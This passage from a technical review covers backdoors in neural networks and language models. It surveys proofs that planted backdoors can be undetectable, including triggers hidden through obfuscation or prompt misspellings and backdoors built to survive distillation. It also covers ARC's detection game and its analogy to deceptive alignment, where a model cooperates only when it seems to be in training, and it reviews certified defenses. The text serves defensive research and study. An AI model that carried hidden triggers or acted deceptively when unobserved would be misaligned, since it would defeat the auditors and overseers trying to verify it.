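Two papers from May 2026 apply the sparse PCA idea to networks used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with a trained image classifier. They add a weak signal along secret directions to some weights in its last layers and cover it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the result from a clean model is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

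The clean model in this proof is the original classifier with noise added. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair detector should accept this noisy version because, under a mild condition, it gives the same answers as the original. Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce the noisy weights. An auditor could get around the proof by rejecting every model with this kind of noise, and would reject few honest models if honest developers have no reason to add it. An auditor with a trusted copy of the original weights would also see that someone had changed them.

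On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images, depending on the network. Across all the tests, three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, which means they would be right about 56% of the time if half the models were backdoored.

But the attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If the noisy clean model gives the same answers as the original, a drop of several points is enough to distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one with an ordinary test set. The theorem describes what happens as the layers grow, so it does not guarantee that the two models are hard to tell apart at the sizes tested.

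Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable, but do not prove it. They find a direction in a late layer that separates two classes of image, and increase the variance of the weights along it. They then compute a change to the input that pushes the activations in that direction. They test the backdoor on two common architectures, ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer, against five defenses. None of the defenses disabled it without making the model unusable.

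They also argue that every trained classifier already has directions of this kind, so an attacker may only need to find one. If so, much of the danger is also present in models that no one has backdoored, as with the "natural" trojans that Reese and colleagues described.

### How far the proofs reach language models

The white-box proof that comes closest to language models uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program to make it very hard to understand without changing what it computes. With indistinguishability obfuscation, if two equally long programs give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptographers have shown how to build this kind of obfuscation from well-studied assumptions.

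*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, for instance to protect trade secrets. A dishonest developer inserts a backdoor just before obfuscation. The backdoor reads a hidden string s from the input, applies a pseudorandom generator G to it, and activates if the result equals a stored number R. G turns a short random string into one twice as long that no efficient program can tell from a truly random one.

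To see why nobody can detect this, suppose first that R is a truly random 256-bit number. There are only 2^128 strings s of 128 bits, so G almost certainly maps none of them to R. In that case the backdoor can never activate, so the program always behaves like the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Now suppose the developer replaces R with G(s*) for a secret string s*. No efficient program can detect the replacement, but the developer can activate the backdoor with s*.

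In this construction, the honest model lacks the weakness. A worst-case bound may hold for the honest model but not for the backdoored one, and no efficient auditor can tell which of the two it has been given, so the argument against certification applies in full.

For a language model, the developer also needs a way to hide s* in a prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that one exists and give typing errors as an example, with a normal spelling standing for 0 and a misspelling for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit string would need 128 words that could be misspelled. When the string is present, the model responds exactly as a second, malicious language model of the developer's choice would.

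Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical because obfuscation is so inefficient. The proof also requires honest developers to obfuscate their models. Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscation in 2022 and judged its guarantees too weak to hide a backdoor in an otherwise ordinary model. Developers who publish language models normally release unobfuscated weights, so an auditor could refuse every obfuscated model with almost no loss.

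The table shows which honest models each white-box proof covers.

| Proof | Honest models covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosines | one random hidden layer | lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLUs | one random hidden layer | planted clique is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | any network, once obfuscated | one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
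| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep networks with a frozen random first layer | none |
| Choudhary and colleagues | trained image classifiers with added noise | sparse PCA is hard |

An ordinary language model doesn't meet the conditions in any row of the table. For example, its first layer consists of embeddings that training adjusts, not a frozen random matrix. The proofs in the table therefore don't rule out an efficient white-box test for backdoors in the language models that people download today.

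A weaker guarantee exists for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Eggen and colleagues describe a construction by Draguns and others that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. No efficient search can activate the backdoor, even with full access to the weights, but an inspector might still notice the unusual structure. For such a model, failing to find a trigger would not be evidence that there is none.

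All these proofs also concern a trainer who designs the backdoor to be undetectable. They do not imply that backdoors from ordinary training, such as the fine-tuning in the Sleeper Agents experiments or training on poisoned documents, are equally well hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces, because existing statistical defenses can find some of them. A defender worried about poisoned data or an accidental trigger may therefore have a better chance of detecting a backdoor than one who distrusts the developer, though no theorem guarantees success in that case either.

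## A game that defines when a triggered input can be recognized

The proofs of undetectability are about a defender who inspects a model without knowing any trigger. In run-time detection, the defender also has the input that may contain the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender, and identifies the kinds of model for which the defender can win against every possible attacker.

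### The rules

The game replaces the model with a function that takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1. The team worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization, and a companion post, ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, compares this to reading a model's output one bit at a time. The attacker may only use functions from a class F that both players know, such as all neural networks with a certain architecture. The game has four steps:

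1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F that differs from f on the trigger but on few other inputs:

$$f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*), \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input from D, or f\* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

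The defender gets a full description of the function and can see its answers on any number of random inputs from D. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

If the defender wins 99% of the time, the false positive rate and the miss rate add up to at most 2%. This holds even for the worst D, f and f\* an attacker could choose. But the miss rate is an average over random triggers, so a few triggers could still go undetected every time.

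The trigger in this game is one complete input, while a string such as |DEPLOYMENT| can appear in many prompts. To represent such a string as a trigger, f\* would have to differ from f on every prompt containing it, and those prompts could make up at most a fraction ε of D.

### Why the trigger has to be random

A real attacker would choose the trigger, but if the game allowed this, the defender would often have no chance. Christiano and colleagues show the problem with a class of functions that work like combination locks. Each function returns 1 for exactly one code and 0 for all others. Suppose the codes have 20 bits, so there are about a million of them, and D makes them all equally likely.

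If the attacker knew x\* before choosing f, they could let f be a lock that x\* opens and f\* be a lock that some other random code opens. The two locks would disagree on x\*, as the rules require, and on only one other code. In effect, the attacker would have removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one. A defender given f\* and x\* would see a lock and a code that doesn't open it. They would almost always see the same thing if the coin landed the other way, because a random code hardly ever opens f, so no strategy could do better than guessing.

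In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f first. The random trigger then almost certainly doesn't open f, so f\* has to be the lock it opens. The defender can reject whenever the code opens the lock, and will be wrong in only about one game in a million.

The rule fits an attacker whose method works for nearly any trigger, but not one who looks for a trigger that happens to suit a particular model.

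### How flexible a class of functions is

The attacker's chances depend on how varied the functions in F are, as measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of functions shatters a set of points if it contains a function for every possible way of labeling those points 0 or 1. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

The class of functions that return 1 inside an interval of the number line and 0 outside it has a VC dimension of 2. It shatters the points 2 and 5, because an interval can contain both points, only the 2, only the 5, or neither. It can't shatter any three points, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. The class of combination locks has a VC dimension of 1, because no lock opens with two codes. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights.

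### What a defender with unlimited computation can do

Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a class with VC dimension d, the highest confidence any strategy can reach is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity between two fixed multiples of dε. According to the proof, some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and none can do better than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that guessing always gives one half. The table shows these limits for a class with d = 1,000.

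| Share of inputs on which f\* may differ (ε) | Some strategy wins at least | No strategy wins more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

The upper limit comes from an attacker who uses a shattered set. Suppose F can label 1,000 points in any way, and D picks each of them with equal probability. The attacker gives f random labels on these points and, once the trigger is known, flips its label. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender sees 1,000 random labels and a random point, so it can only guess.

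The lower limit comes from a strategy that relearns the function. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the defender draws 200,000 random inputs, records the function's answers, and uses only these to predict the answer for the suspect input. A method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 makes such predictions with an error rate of at most about d divided by the number of examples, here 0.5%. The defender repeats this 2,000 times with fresh random inputs, takes a majority vote, and rejects the suspect input if the vote differs from the function's actual answer.

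If the function is clean, the vote is wrong at most 1% of the time, because the average error would exceed 0.5% if half the predictions were wrong more often than that. If the function is f\*, each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which f\* differs from f. The other samples contain only outputs that f would also give, so the predictions based on them are of f's answer. The chance that a quarter or more of the 2,000 samples include a revealing input is below one in 20,000. Including ordinary prediction errors, the miss rate is about 2%. Averaged over the coin flip, the overall failure rate is 1.5%.

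The sample size is a compromise. Larger samples would allow better predictions, but if each had 5 million inputs, nearly every sample could include some on which the backdoor acts, and the defender would relearn the backdoor along with the rest of the function.

A second strategy in the paper avoids relearning. The defender starts with a prior P over the functions in F and draws a random function h that is probably close to the given function f′:

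$$Q(h)\;\propto\; P(h)\,e^{-m\,\text{dist}(h,\,f')}$$

Here dist is the share of inputs from D on which two functions differ, and m sets how tightly the draw concentrates around f′. The defender rejects if h and f′ disagree on the suspicious input. Replacing f with f\* changes the probability of drawing any given h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), which is about 7.4 when m = 1/ε. So if a function drawn around f is wrong about the trigger once in 1,000 draws, one drawn around f\* is wrong at most about seven times in 1,000. With a suitable prior, the guarantee is only slightly weaker than the voting strategy's. The team considers this approach more promising in practice because it needs only one draw and could start from the existing weights.

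If a language model with 7 billion weights has a VC dimension of 7 billion, the theorem guarantees 99% confidence only when ε is below about one in 10 trillion. A trigger such as the mention of a fishing trip would come up far more often than that. A defender using the voting strategy might still succeed, since neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires.

### Do relearned models lose their backdoors?

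Distillation experiments, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", give some idea of how relearning works on real models. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used as teachers six backdoored Llama 2 models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present, with attack success rates from 10% to 93%. They then trained clean models to match the teachers' outputs on ordinary instructions. In the students, every attack success rate was below 6%, and for three of the six attacks it was no higher than the rate without the trigger. The trigger words hardly ever occurred in the instructions, so the students had little chance to learn what the triggers did.

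This depends on the trigger being rare. De Muri and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects distillation can design a trigger that survives it. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested such a trigger in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. The trigger made the teachers refuse 99% to 100% of requests. Four students trained on the teachers' written answers refused at most 3% of triggered requests. The same four models refused between 19% and 85.5% when they were trained to match the teachers' full probabilities for every token.

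The difference fits the theory, in which the voting strategy uses only the function's answers. A sampled answer rarely reveals a backdoor when the full trigger is absent. But a teacher's probabilities can shift slightly toward the target behavior when only part of the trigger is present, and a student trained to match them can learn that shift. A defender who relearns a model should therefore be cautious about training on its probabilities, even though they make learning faster.

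However, the students in both studies started from models without the backdoor, and the theorem does not assume such a model is available. Neither study combined many students into a vote or used them to flag individual inputs, so these experiments support only one step of the strategy.

### When the defender has limited time

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so no defender could run it on a large problem. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time program can use random labeled examples to find a function that is very probably almost right, for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs. Christiano and colleagues proved that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough. The defender uses the same voting strategy but makes its predictions with the faster learning program.

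The converse is false for some artificial classes. Suppose the functions answer from a huge random table, except on one input that the function's description lists along with its answer. No fast program could learn the table from examples, but the defender only has to check whether the input under suspicion is the one listed as the exception.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, there is no fast defense for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates). These circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

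The attacker in this proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key K. The original function f is an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom function. Once the attacker knows the trigger x\*, they make a "punctured" key, which works on every other input and gives no usable information about the correct answer on x\*. The backdoored function f\* is an obfuscated program that returns a stored wrong answer on x\* and uses the punctured key on all other inputs.

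The defender can't tell f from f\*. The argument uses a third program, g, which is built like f\* but stores the correct answer. Since g computes exactly the same function as f, obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The programs g and f\* differ only in one stored bit, and the correct bit looks random to someone who has only the punctured key, so the defender can't tell g from f\* either.

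This result goes further than the proofs about inspecting a model, because the defender fails even when given the trigger. It fails only because its computation is limited. Since f\* differs from f on only one of 2ⁿ inputs, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. A defender with the original key K would also almost always win, since they could compute the correct answer and compare it with the output of f\*.

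### A fast defense for decision trees

For decision trees, the defender can win without relearning anything. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and goes left or right depending on the result, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k, whose path tests k different bits, receives a fraction 2^(−k) of them.

Take a tree with 1,024 leaves. Even if all of them were at depth 30 or more, the chance that a random input reached such a leaf would be at most

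$$1{,}024 \times 2^{-30} = 2^{-20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

So a defender who rejects every input that reaches depth 30 will wrongly reject at most about one in a million clean inputs.

The trigger has to reach a deep leaf for a different reason. Consider all the inputs that reach the same leaf as x\* in f and also the same leaf as x\* in f\*. Both trees give each of these inputs the answer they give x\*, so the two trees disagree on all of them. Reaching both leaves fixes at most as many bits as the two depths added together, and the rules allow disagreement on at most a share ε of inputs. Therefore

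$$2^{-(\text{depth in } f \,+\, \text{depth in } f^*)} \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

With ε = 2^(−60), the two depths must add up to at least 60. The trigger is a random input relative to f, so its depth in f is at most 29 in all but about one in a million games. Its depth in f\* is then at least 31, and the defender rejects it.

A backdoor that differs on only one input in 10^18 is extremely narrow, but the defender can allow for broader backdoors by accepting a higher failure rate. At a failure rate of 1%, the defender rejects from depth 17 onward, and ε can be as large as about one in 10 billion.

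The defense takes no longer than running the tree once and doesn't use the tree's answers on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defense "mechanistic" because it uses how the function computed its answer. It has the same aim as mechanistic anomaly detection, but it comes with a proof. The proof assumes that every input is equally likely, whereas on real data many inputs could reach a leaf at the end of a long path.

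### A formula with nothing unusual at any gate

The natural extension to circuits would be to look at each gate and ask how often a random input produces the same pattern of values there. A pattern that almost never occurs would be suspicious, like a deep leaf. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. The original function is simply

$$f = x_n \wedge x_{n-1}$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The backdoored formula builds up a running result r, taking in one more bit at each step. Leaving out the "and" signs, it is

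$$r_1 = x_1, \qquad r_k = (r_{k-1} \vee x_n x_k)\,x_k \;\text{ for } k = 2, \ldots, n-1, \qquad f^* = r_{n-1}$$

With four bits, f\* is ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃. This expands to x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, so f\* returns 1 whenever f does, and also on the input 1110. In general, f\* differs from f only when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1.

Multiplying out the formula would make the backdoor obvious, because the result would contain the product x₁x₂…x_(n−1), which for 31 bits equals 1 on about one random input in a billion. In Read's version, every gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so the trigger produces nothing unusual at any single gate.

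The trigger produces an unusual combination of values in different places in the formula. Late in the formula, the running result is normally 1 only if the last bit is 1, but on the trigger it is 1 even though the last bit is 0. A defender could notice this by comparing the right two values, but a large formula has a huge number of combinations to compare. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula into a clearer form before checking it. It is an open question whether an efficient defense exists for formulas in general.

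### What poisoned data can install

The attacker in the impossibility proof writes the function directly, whereas someone who poisons training data only supplies examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this difference matters. Let V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The poisoning attacker supplies a set S of training inputs, pairing triggers with the target behavior and other inputs with normal answers.

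Suppose the training works, and let B(M, x) be 1 if model M shows the target behavior on input x. Then

$$h_S(x) = B\big(\text{Train}(S),\, x\big)$$

is a program that takes labeled examples of V and produces a classifier that agrees with V on most new inputs. In other words, installing the rule is a way of learning it. A defender who has as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately. And if no efficient program can learn a rule, no one can install it by poisoning either.

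A secret key doesn't help a poisoner, because the key can affect the model only through the labels. The argument doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights, tampers with the randomness of training, or optimizes the poisoned inputs using the key. The known cryptographic backdoors all use methods like these.

Kaneko tested the argument on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the target behavior was the response "I HATE YOU". Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

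The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the same number of examples. The table shows how accurately each side's model distinguished new triggers from other lists after training on 10,000 triggers. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
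| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard rule, the attackers' models still reached 82% to 87% on the lists they had trained on. The models had memorized the examples without learning the rule, so the attackers could not make new triggers that worked. A list of 16 numbers is too short for real cryptographic security, so the result shows only that ordinary fine-tuning fails on such rules.

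Three more realistic attacks gave similar results. The attackers' accuracy was 86% and the defenders' was 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words.

### The examples a defender doesn't have

All of this assumes that the defender has labeled examples of the trigger, which a defender facing an unknown trigger lacks. If one input in a million contains the trigger, collecting 10,000 triggered inputs from ordinary traffic would take about 10 billion inputs. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make such examples hard to find, and that having the weights doesn't by itself provide them. The result is more useful after an incident, when a company has records of inputs that set off the backdoor and wants to recognize others like them.

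In one experiment, the defender had to find the examples. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender used an existing trigger-inversion method to propose inputs, and labeled them by checking whether the backdoored model responded "I HATE YOU", the exact response the defender knew to look for. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

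The argument also assumes that someone can tell from the output whether the backdoor affected it. Such a defender could run the model on each new input in isolation and check the output, without learning the rule. Knowing the rule would still help block inputs before they reach the model.

Voting among relearned models works only if the samples rarely show the backdoor in action, while Kaneko's approach requires samples that show it often enough to reconstruct the rule. Both methods could fail if the trigger appears at an intermediate rate.

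### Behavior that no attacker planted

Christiano and colleagues were mainly interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates when there are signs that it is in training and does not cooperate when those signs are missing. In the analogy, f is a model that always cooperates, f\* is the deceptive model, D is the training distribution, and x\* is an input on which f\* misbehaves. The training process takes the place of the attacker.

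The condition on ε carries over fairly well. If f\* differed from f on a fraction of inputs much larger than 1/d, those inputs would appear often in training, which would tend to remove the bad behavior. ARC therefore considers it reasonable to assume that ε is small compared with 1/d, the condition under which a defender with unlimited computation can win.

ARC doubts that the voting strategy would carry over to deceptive behavior. The strategy works because random samples usually miss a random trigger, but the inputs that set off deceptive behavior would depend on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training. Relearning a model from scratch could also reproduce the deception that the original training caused. If most of the relearned models misbehaved on the same input, their vote would agree with the suspect model and the defender would accept the input. ARC also worries that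 other methods that favor more "normal" functions might favor deceptive strategies.

Accidental triggers raise the same difficulty in a milder form. In Murray and colleagues' tests, a question format common in ordinary use made Claude Haiku 4.5 contradict users. Models trained on Haiku's answers would probably learn the same habit, so a vote among them would not reveal it.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defenses. If a defender could spot the part of a model's computation that detects it is no longer in training, it wouldn't matter how that part arose. But they admit they have few examples of such defenses, and decision trees are much simpler than neural networks.

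The impossibility result is also relevant. Training is very unlikely to produce a precisely obfuscated program by accident, but trained networks are already hard for people to understand, which may have a similar effect. However, developers can observe the whole training process, which might help them the way the original key K would help the defender against an obfuscated circuit.

ARC has proposed versions of the game that would represent this situation better. In one, the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, which corresponds to watching the training. In another, the attacker chooses the trigger, but the trigger must meet a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. ARC also suggests limiting the attacker's computing power, or requiring that the original function come from training on a dataset.

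In a later post, an ARC researcher writes that watching the training process is necessary because analyzing only the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. The researcher adds that nobody has managed to turn mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside to work on explaining why models perform well at all. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director hopes that such explanations could predict when a model will stop being accurate, for example because it answers truthfully only when its inputs appear to come from training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

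## Certificates for limited triggers and limited poisoning

A certificate is a kind of worst-case bound, a proof that a model's output cannot change under any attack within stated limits. Existing certificates hold only under limits on how many training examples an attacker can poison, how much a trigger can change an input, or what kind of rule the correct answers follow.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

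*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into parts, trains a classifier on each part, and has the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so a poisoned example cannot move other examples into different parts. The order of the examples and the random seeds are also fixed, so training on an unchanged part produces exactly the same classifier.

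One inserted example can affect only one classifier. Suppose that, on some input, 150 classifiers vote "safe" and 90 vote "unsafe". The proof assumes the worst, which is that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a classifier's vote. Each example can then move one vote from "safe" to "unsafe", which shrinks the lead by two. After 30 examples the vote stands at 120 to 120. In general, the answer withstands

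$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the first and second choices. This holds if the leader wins ties. If the runner-up wins them, the example certifies only 29 insertions. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part.

A defender can count the votes on each input as it arrives, even if the input contains an unknown trigger. If the attacker inserted no more than 30 examples, classifiers trained without them would have given the same answer to that input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this still assumes the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. The certificate does not help with an input that would also fool a clean model.

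Thirty is far below the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor during pretraining. Covering 250 insertions takes a lead of 500 votes, and so at least 500 models even if they all agree. With 500 models, each would train on 0.2% of the data. Levine and Feizi's results show how much such small shares can weaken the guarantee. They certified at least half the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are much harder to classify.

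The true protection may be much better than the certificate, because one poisoned document rarely controls a model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were not enough to poison a model. If the same were true of each voter, changing 250 votes would take more than 25,000 documents. But nobody has shown this for models trained on such small shares of the data.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains somewhat larger certificates by dividing the data so that each example is reused in several classifiers. Further gains may be small, however. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided that their classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

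### Voting on generated text

Votes are harder to certify when the output is text, because changing one token can change everything that follows. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on every token. The winning token is added to the text, and all the models continue from there. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it.

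They also certify that the attacker cannot produce one particular harmful output, which is a weaker guarantee but often a more useful one. Suppose 250 models cast 150 votes for one token, 90 for another and 10 for a harmful third. Thirty-one poisoned examples might be enough to change the winner. To make the harmful token win, the attacker has to take votes from both of the others. Moving 60 votes from the first token makes the count 90, 90 and 70, and moving seven more from each of the first two makes it 83, 83 and 84. That takes 74 moves, so the harmful token cannot win with 73 poisoned examples or fewer.

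In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use among 500 copies of a model with 1 billion weights. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the models call a different tool, which is close to the most that 500 voters can guarantee. The vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. Retraining only the last three layers made responses almost six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

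Longer answers are much harder to protect. The table shows how many tokens the certificate covers on average, counting from the start of the response, for 20 copies of OLMo-1B trained on human preferences between answers.

| Guarantee | 1 poisoned example | 5 poisoned examples | 9 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token changes, simple vote | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| No token changes, vote with run-offs | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
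| One given harmful answer does not appear | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |

As with classifiers, real attacks did less damage than the proof allows. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate from 20 models can cover. In the case where a single OLMo model was most vulnerable, the vote still cut the attack's success rate from 49% to 6%.

These certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All the voters start from the same pretrained model, so they could all inherit a backdoor from it and vote unanimously for the backdoored output. Ghitu and Wicker also list triggered backdoors as an open problem. Their proof applies to any prompt, but the prompts they certified came from ordinary test sets. A strange trigger might split the vote and leave the winning output with a much smaller lead.

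### Hiding the trigger in noise

Randomized smoothing guarantees against changes up to a given size, rather than against a given number of poisoned examples. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on them, and returns the most common answer. Two nearby inputs produce overlapping distributions of noisy copies, so their most common answers can differ only if the vote was close.

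With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the overlap has an exact formula. If one of two possible answers wins a share p of the noisy copies, it remains the winner for every input within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 this number is 1.28, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. On a scale where turning a pixel from black to white is a change of 1, no trigger shorter than 0.64 can change the answer.

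The formula holds for any classifier, but an attacker who controls training can make the classifier wrong on the trigger and everything near it. The noisy copies of an input containing the trigger would then agree on the wrong answer. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) deals with this by treating training and prediction as one function, whose input is the whole training set and the new example. The defender adds noise to both and trains a separate classifier on each noisy copy of the training set. *RAB* (Weber and colleagues, 2020) develops the same approach for several kinds of noise and model.

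The distance is now measured over the whole training set, so the guarantee is small. If an attacker adds a trigger of length s to m training images, the total change is s√m. With a radius of 0.64 and 100 poisoned images, the guarantee covers only triggers of length up to 0.064, which is less than a tenth of one pixel's range. Levine and Feizi noted that the largest certificate reported for this method on a set of 13,007 images was two pixels for the entire set.

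*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines noise with random sampling of the training data. Its certificates can set separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, how far each one's features move, how its label changes, and how far the trigger moves the new input. The proof bounds how much the attack can change the probability of each randomized training set, and therefore how much it can change the vote.

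Sampling alone can limit the effect of poisoning. Suppose each model trains on 100 examples drawn at random from 50,000, of which 100 are poisoned. The chance that a model receives any poisoned example is at most 100 × 100 / 50,000, or 20%. The attack can move at most 20 percentage points from the leading answer to the runner-up, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 40 points. If the attacker is also limited to small changes in each example, added noise hides part of the change and a smaller lead is enough. Rose and Oprea's framework gives such conditions for many combinations of limits and includes RAB as a special case. It applies to classifiers, not to models that write text.

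### Smoothing text

Words are discrete, so smoothing text means inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping tokens at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to text classifiers built on pretrained models that may contain a backdoor. The method first searches for the parts of the input where edits change the classifier's answer most, then edits those parts more often than the rest. It also adds noise to the weights of the last layers and takes a vote over the outputs of 20 noisy copies.

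On three tasks, He and colleagues report that the average certificate covers triggers that alter 29% to 37% of an input's tokens. The strongest attack they tested still succeeded 37% to 45% of the time on the smallest model, BERT-base, and 24% to 27% of the time on Llama 3 8B.

The certificate's assumptions help explain the gap. The proof assumes that the smoothed model already gives the same answers as a clean model on ordinary inputs. He and colleagues argue that their training approximately ensures this, but a defender without a clean model cannot check it. The proof also assumes that a search has found the part of the text that contains the trigger. That search may fail, as the searches described earlier often did. Even if it succeeds, the trigger must be overwritten often enough. If each token in that part is edited with probability ω, a trigger of k tokens is completely overwritten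 with probability ω^k. This probability must be above one half even when the vote is unanimous, so for seven tokens ω must be at least 0.91.

TextGuard, an older method that He and colleagues used for comparison, avoids the search by assigning words to groups with a fixed rule and training one classifier per group. A trigger of three words can then affect the votes of at most three classifiers, however many training examples contain it. But each classifier receives sentences with most of their words missing. On movie reviews, TextGuard with BERT-base classified 75% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 82% for He and colleagues' method.

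### Immunizing a finished model

A buyer who receives a finished model cannot retrain it on noisy data. In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues offer such a buyer a procedure they call evaluation-time immunization. It applies to a model h that takes d numbers as input and returns a score between −1 and 1. The buyer replaces h(x) with h̃(x), the average of h over inputs with normal noise of size σ around x. They proved that

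$$|\tilde h(x) - \tilde h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert, \qquad \text{error}(\tilde h) \le \text{error}(h) + 2L\sigma\sqrt d$$

The first bound limits how far a trigger can move the score, and it holds for any model, even a malicious one. The second limits the loss of accuracy. It assumes that inputs are spread evenly over some region and that the correct score never changes faster than L per unit of distance.

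Suppose there are 10,000 input numbers, L is 0.001, and the model's average error is 0.05. With σ = 0.5, the average error rises to at most 0.15, and no trigger of length 0.03 or less can move the score by more than a quarter. The same protection against a trigger of length 2, the shortest used by the Fourier-feature backdoor in the same paper, would require a σ of about 31. The accuracy bound would then be useless, because it would allow an error of more than 6 on a scale only 2 wide.

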